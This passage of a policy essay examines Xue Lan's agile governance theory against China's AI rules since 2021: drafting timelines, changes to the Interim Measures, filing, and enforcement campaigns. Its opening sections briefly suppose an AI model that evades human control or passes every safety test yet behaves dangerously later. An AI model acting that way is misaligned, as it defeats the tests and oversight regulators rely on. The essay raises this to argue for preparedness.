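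Xue himself is worried. In a July 2026 People's Daily interview, translated by Pekingnology (2026), he sorted AI's risks into misuse, loss of control and wider effects on society, and called loss of control the "most concerning". He said that "advance preparation is essential" and that past experience will not solve new problems. He thinks humanity must retain ultimate control over AI systems and avoid a stage at which AI keeps improving itself without human engineers. He has voiced concern since at least 2023, when he co-wrote the paper on extreme AI risks, and in September 2024 he signed an international statement asking governments to set up institutions for AI emergency preparedness.

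In the same interview Xue praised China for introducing laws and regulations quickly "when a problem emerges". That is good practice for most of the harms he discussed, but preparing for loss of control means acting before the problem emerges, and he didn't say how the two approaches fit together.

His general theory adds to the difficulty because it accepts gaps in early rules, and an irreversible accident leaves no time to close them. His exception for "clear danger" may not help, because the danger from a model that might evade control may not be clear until the model has evaded it.

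The theory can probably accommodate his concern through classification, since Xue's scheme doesn't require light tools for every class of AI. Regulators could put models with dangerous capabilities in a separate class and require their developers to pass certain tests before continuing, with no guarantee of a warning first. The tests and thresholds could still change as researchers learn more, so a frontier safety policy would be agile in its details. But the burden of proof within that class would shift to the developer, which is a larger change than Xue's language of nudges and partnership suggests.

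This would be enough only if dangerous capabilities show up in tests before they cause harm, which Zhang and colleagues' proposal relies on. If a model can pass every test and still behave dangerously later, regulators would need limits that don't depend on test results, such as a ban on unsupervised self-improvement. Xue has called for avoiding that stage but hasn't proposed a rule to prevent it, and a company close to reaching it would have strong commercial reasons to continue. Zhong recounts that OpenAI did slow the expansion of its models in August 2026 because of growing risks, but that was the company's own decision.

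## What China's AI rules since 2021 show

Since 2021 the CAC has led on five sets of binding rules for particular uses of AI. The table gives the dates when the CAC published each draft and final text, and when companies had to start complying.

| Rules on | Draft | Final text | In force | Days from draft to force | Problem addressed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recommendation algorithms | 27 Aug 2021 | 4 Jan 2022 | 1 Mar 2022 | 186 | Addictive feeds, unfair pricing, harmful content |
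| Deep synthesis | 28 Jan 2022 | 11 Dec 2022 | 10 Jan 2023 | 347 | Faked faces, voices and scenes |
| Generative AI (the Interim Measures) | 11 Apr 2023 | 13 Jul 2023 | 15 Aug 2023 | 126 | Unlawful or false output from chatbots and image generators |
| Labelling of AI content | 14 Sep 2024 | 14 Mar 2025 | 1 Sep 2025 | 352 | People mistaking AI content for real |
| Human-like interactive services | 27 Dec 2025 | 10 Apr 2026 | 15 Jul 2026 | 200 | Emotional dependence on AI companions |

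"Deep synthesis" is the official term for using AI to generate or alter text, images, sound and video. Four of the five documents are departmental rules. The labelling measures rank slightly lower because regulators issued them as a notice instead of a ministerial order. Officials who punish a breach of these measures have to rely on other laws and rules.

On 8 May 2026 the CAC, the state planning agency and the industry ministry issued a policy framework for AI agents, systems that carry out tasks for a user as well as answering questions. Geopolitechs published a translation in *China's first policy framework for AI agents*. The framework is a set of "Implementation Opinions" and, like the 2022 opinions on science ethics, does not bind companies. It provides for filing, testing and product recalls for agents in sensitive sectors, but only "in accordance with laws, regulations, regulatory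 requirements, and security standards". A regulator that wants to recall a medical agent therefore still needs the power to do so from another source.

### Xue's part in the rules

No published drafting record connects Xue or the Expert Committee to any of the five rules. The closest institutional link is the Ministry of Science and Technology, which set up the committee and co-issued the Interim Measures with the CAC and five other bodies. The ministry did not help issue the other four rules or the agent framework. Xue may still have advised officials in private.

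The wording of the rules also suggests other origins. Article 3 of the Interim Measures calls for supervision that is "inclusive and prudent" as well as classified and graded, and the CAC's draft on human-like services repeats both phrases. The State Council was already using "inclusive and prudent" for its approach to the sharing economy in 2017, before the 2019 Principles. The Interim Measures adopted classification eight months before Xue, Jia and Zhao published their scheme.

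Ethics review is a more plausible place to look for Xue's influence, since the Expert Committee's 2021 norms and the 2022 opinions on science ethics both used the phrase "agile governance". In April 2026 ten departments issued trial measures on AI ethics review, which the law firm Han Kun says turn abstract principles into procedural thresholds that organisations can apply and others can check. But a shared subject does not show who influenced whom. The five binding rules can show whether Chinese regulators act as Xue recommends, but not whether they do so because of him.

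### Speed

The median Chinese rule took 200 days to go from draft to entry into force. The EU's AI Act took more than three years, from the European Commission's proposal in April 2021 to entry into force in August 2024, and most of its duties applied later. The comparison somewhat favors China, because the Act is a statute covering many uses of AI, and a narrow departmental rule ought to be quicker.

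Drafting time also leaves out any years a technology was in use before anyone proposed a rule. Generative AI has the clearest starting point, OpenAI's release of ChatGPT on 30 November 2022. The CAC published its draft 132 days after that release, and the Interim Measures took effect 258 days after it. Pi (2024) notes in *Missing Value Chain in Generative AI Governance China as an example* that Baidu's chatbot Ernie Bot became fully available to the Chinese public only around the beginning of September 2023, after the company had filed it and the government had approved it. China therefore had a rule in force before one of its main chatbots was generally available, which is closer to Xue's ideal than it came with any of the other rules.

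Regulation of recommendation algorithms took much longer. Chen and Xu point out in *State, Society, and Market* that People's Daily was already attacking "electronic opium" on the internet in September 2017. The rule on recommendation algorithms took effect four and a half years later. Deepfakes became a public issue in China at the end of August 2019, when the face-swapping app ZAO spread rapidly, more than three years before the deep synthesis rule took effect. In that case, however, a rule on online audio and video had already required a conspicuous label on fakes made with deep learning since January 2020. Xue recommends this sequence of a narrow early duty followed by a fuller rule.

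No obvious event marks the start of human-like services. Fudan University's *Using Institutional Safeguards to Prevent the Risks of Artificial Intimacy* (2026) describes risks that became more prominent as the services grew "in recent years", so the 200 days measure only how fast officials can draft rules.

Chinese regulators move quickly partly because they reuse old tools. Chen and Xu trace the duty to prevent addiction to a 2005 system for online games, which regulators later extended to short videos and then to generative AI. Regulators first required algorithm filing in the recommendation rule and kept the requirement in the next two. Officials who copy a tested tool into a new rule take less risk than Xue's theory implies, because they already know how companies respond to it. Departmental rules are also quick to issue because they need no vote in the legislature, whether or not their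 drafters accept Xue's theory.

### Learning before and after a rule takes effect

The CAC changed the Interim Measures a great deal between the April 2023 draft and the final text.

| Subject | April draft | Final text |
|---|---|---|
| Scope | Developing or using generative AI products to serve the public (Art. 2) | Services to the public; research and in-house use are exempt (Art. 2) |
| Accuracy of output | Content must be true and accurate (Art. 4) | Providers must take effective measures to improve accuracy and reliability (Art. 4) |
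| Training data | Providers must guarantee that data are true, accurate, objective and diverse (Art. 7) | Providers must take effective measures to improve these qualities (Art. 7) |
| Unlawful output | Providers must retrain the model, or take similar steps, within three months to prevent a repeat (Art. 15) | Providers must stop it promptly, correct the model and report it; no retraining deadline (Art. 14) |
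| Overuse | Prevent addiction among all users (Art. 10) | Prevent it among minors (Art. 10) |
| Penalties where no statute applies | Warning and order to correct, then suspension or termination and a fine of 10,000 to 100,000 yuan (Art. 20) | Warning and order to correct, then suspension; no fine (Art. 21) |

Every change in the table helped companies. Some also corrected a plain mistake, since no developer in 2023 could guarantee that a chatbot's answers would be true. Pi thinks the softer wording on training data brought the rule into line with what the industry could do. The CAC may have learned what was feasible from the comments it received, or given way to lobbying, or both, and comparing the two texts can't show which.

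The CAC also narrowed its rules on human-like services. Its December 2025 draft covered services that offer "emotional interaction". The final version, in a Japanese translation by the law firm City-Yuwa, covers only those that offer *continuing* emotional interaction, so a shopping assistant that merely sounds friendly would probably fall outside it.

All of this happened before the rules applied to anyone. Xue also expects rules to be revised once they are in use, but none of the five appears to have been formally amended since taking effect, although the two newest have been in effect only briefly. In July 2026 the CAC published a draft amendment to its general measures on internet services, which are not among the five. It would require providers to verify users' account information dynamically, as Mok (2026) reports in *Cyberspace Administration of China, Measures for the Administration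 of Internet Information Services*.

Regulators have also changed how they treat companies that build products on somebody else's model. Pi criticised the Interim Measures for giving every "provider" the same duties. An app developer that rents access to a model cannot prevent discrimination in the choice of training data, because it never sees the data. The deep synthesis rule had separated service providers from those who supply the technology, but the Interim Measures dropped the distinction. The authorities have since restored part of it in practice. A company that uses an interface to call a model already on file now registers separately with its local cyberspace office, while model filings go to the CAC itself. The Interim Measures do not mention this registration.

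The duty to prevent addiction among adults has also partly returned. The CAC removed it from the Interim Measures in 2023, but the 2026 rule on human-like services requires anti-addiction measures for AI companions, with extra protection for minors and elderly users, according to Latham & Watkins' *China Introduces Rules for AI Companion and Emotional Interaction Services* (2026). The newer rule is better targeted, because people are more likely to become dependent on an artificial partner than on a translation tool.

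Regulators have been slower to correct the recommendation rule, which has banned unreasonable price discrimination by algorithm since March 2022. In January 2026 they issued a trial "negative list" of practices for delivery, ride-hailing, shopping and travel platforms, and in May the CAC was still promising to tackle unfair pricing, discriminatory allocation of orders and excessive penalties for couriers, as China Daily's *China pledges to step up algorithm governance on lifestyle service platforms* (2026) reports. The list came nearly four years after the ban, which is slow for an agile regulator. Either the general ban was too vague or officials had not enforced it firmly enough.

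Chinese regulators therefore do learn from practice, but mostly by adding rules and procedures rather than changing existing text. Labelling, for example, began as a duty in the deep synthesis rule, reappeared in the Interim Measures, and then got its own measures. Adding rules is quicker than amending them, but a company offering an AI companion has to read several overlapping documents to learn what it must do.

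### Partnership

In *A point–line–plane analysis of China's agile approach to AI governance*, Junhua Zhu (2026) studied who takes part in Chinese AI policymaking. He mapped the stakeholders (the points), analysed how they interact (the lines), and then described the governance system as a whole (the plane). He found six main groups, which have converging interests in boosting China's AI capabilities, compete over the agenda for responsible AI, and conflict over the governance of generative AI.

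That last finding matters most for Xue, because China made its fastest binding rule for generative AI. Partnership is easy when everyone wants better models, but state restrictions on those models strain it most. Zhu nevertheless sees a shift towards multistakeholderism, in which groups outside the state share in governing. He thinks trust between the groups will determine whether the agile approach stays immature or becomes an example worth following.

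Chen and Xu, of Northeastern University London and Lancaster University, reach a similar view using a different method. They collected laws, policy papers, industry standards and company rules on the protection of minors and the control of online content, and sorted them by who acted, what tools they used and which norms they followed. They conclude that the state, companies and society produce the rules together.

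Some of their examples are persuasive. The committee that drafted a 2022 set of guidelines on children's AI apps consisted mainly of companies, such as Tencent and Kuaishou, and universities, including Tsinghua. ByteDance put verified under-14 users of its video app Douyin into a restricted mode limited to 40 minutes a day. Even the use of the neutral term "deep synthesis" instead of "deepfake" was reportedly a success for the big technology companies. The CAC publishes shortened versions of filed algorithms, a practice Chen and Xu attribute to companies' wish to protect commercial information.

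But the choice of cases favours the conclusion. Chen and Xu picked these two subjects partly because public and private actors "visibly interact" in them, and they acknowledge that politically sensitive subjects need separate study. The documents they studied also show who issued a text more clearly than whose preferences prevailed. They grant that Chinese social organisations work under considerable state control, so an industry federation's presence on a committee is weak evidence of independent influence.

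Ordinary people have a smaller part in these accounts. Anyone could comment on the draft rule for human-like services by email or letter, and Digital Policy Alert, a tracker of digital regulation, dates the consultation from 27 December 2025 to 25 January 2026. In Chen and Xu's study, parents wanted stricter limits on gaming and welcomed Douyin's restrictions, which suggests that officials and companies responded to public opinion. Yet while companies helped write the guidelines for children's apps, Chen and Xu name no parents' or children's group on the committee that wrote them. This arrangement resembles the partnership Xue described at the Capitol Hill panel and has similar limits.

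### Light penalties and heavy entry requirements

Xue wants regulators to prefer nudges to punishment. Liu and Yang's 2025 analysis of Chinese policy texts from 2017 to 2024 seems to contradict him, since it found that binding rules (hard law) dominate. Chen and Xu, by contrast, see standards and self-regulation becoming more important in the protection of minors. Both can be right, because voluntary tools can spread within one field while binding rules still dominate overall. A binding rule can also be light if its duties are minor or its penalties are small, so the two need separate attention.

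China's AI rules place substantial duties on providers. According to Han Kun's overview of the rules, providers of recommendation algorithms must let users switch off personalised recommendations, explain the basic logic of the system, offer a mode for minors and adapt the service for elderly people. Those whose services could sway public opinion must also file their algorithms and carry out the security assessment. Generative AI providers must label their output, handle complaints, and explain their training data and algorithms to inspectors on request.

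Filing for generative AI works much like licensing, as Ernie Bot's wait for approval shows. At the end of 2025, 748 generative AI services had completed filing and 435 apps had registered, according to MLex's *China's generative AI registry expands as filings, registrations surge in 2025* (2026). By 31 October 2026 the totals had risen to 1,245 and 955, according to the CAC's *关于发布生成式人工智能服务已备案信息的公告（2026年9月至10月）* (2026). The 133 services added in September and October included three that run on mobile phones and one human-like service.

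These figures show that the system lets many products through, but not how many companies gave up or what companies removed from their models to pass. Beijing officials said in February 2026 that individual guidance had cut the average filing time to two months, according to GMT8 Press' *The average duration of filing has been reduced to 2 months* (2026). The guidance fits Xue's idea of partnership well, but two months is a long wait in an industry that moves as fast as he describes.

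Penalties under the AI rules seem lighter than those for older duties on cybersecurity and personal data. In September 2026 Xinhua carried ten enforcement cases that the CAC had selected as typical. Eight involved the older duties, and six of those ended in fines. The other two fell under the AI rules, and neither ended in a fine. A company in Jiangsu ran two websites that gave people access to several large models without the required security assessment. It received a warning and an order to correct the fault and deal strictly with the people responsible. A company in Sichuan offered AI chat and image generation inside WeChat without labels or an assessment, and the authorities ordered it to take the program offline. The lighter penalties may owe more to the limits on what penalties departmental rules can set than to anything like Xue's preference for nudges.

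Much of the enforcement happens through campaigns. In April 2026 the CAC began one against "chaos" in AI applications. Its first targets included unfiled models, weak safety filters, poisoned training data and missing labels. By early July officials had dealt with more than 14,000 AI products, including websites, apps and agents, and removed over 6 million pieces of content, Xinhua reported. The second phase targeted false information, vulgarity, impersonation and harm to minors. In that phase, officials had removed another 5.61 million items and dealt with 49,000 accounts and 2,400 websites and apps by 2 September, according to Xinhua. The offenders included people who had used AI to rewrite the plots of classic novels such as *Journey to the West*.

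Some of the methods were cooperative. Officials in Zhejiang visited major platforms to give each one tailored compliance advice, and Huawei began checking in its app store whether generative AI apps had filed. Companies that refused to correct faults risked warnings, fines, removal from app stores or closure, the kind of escalation that makes a nudge credible. But a campaign concentrates enforcement into a few months, whereas Xue's method requires regulators to keep watching and adjusting. The published totals also count together all the products that officials "dealt with", whether officials closed them or developers fixed them after a warning, so nobody outside the CAC can tell how often a nudge was enough.
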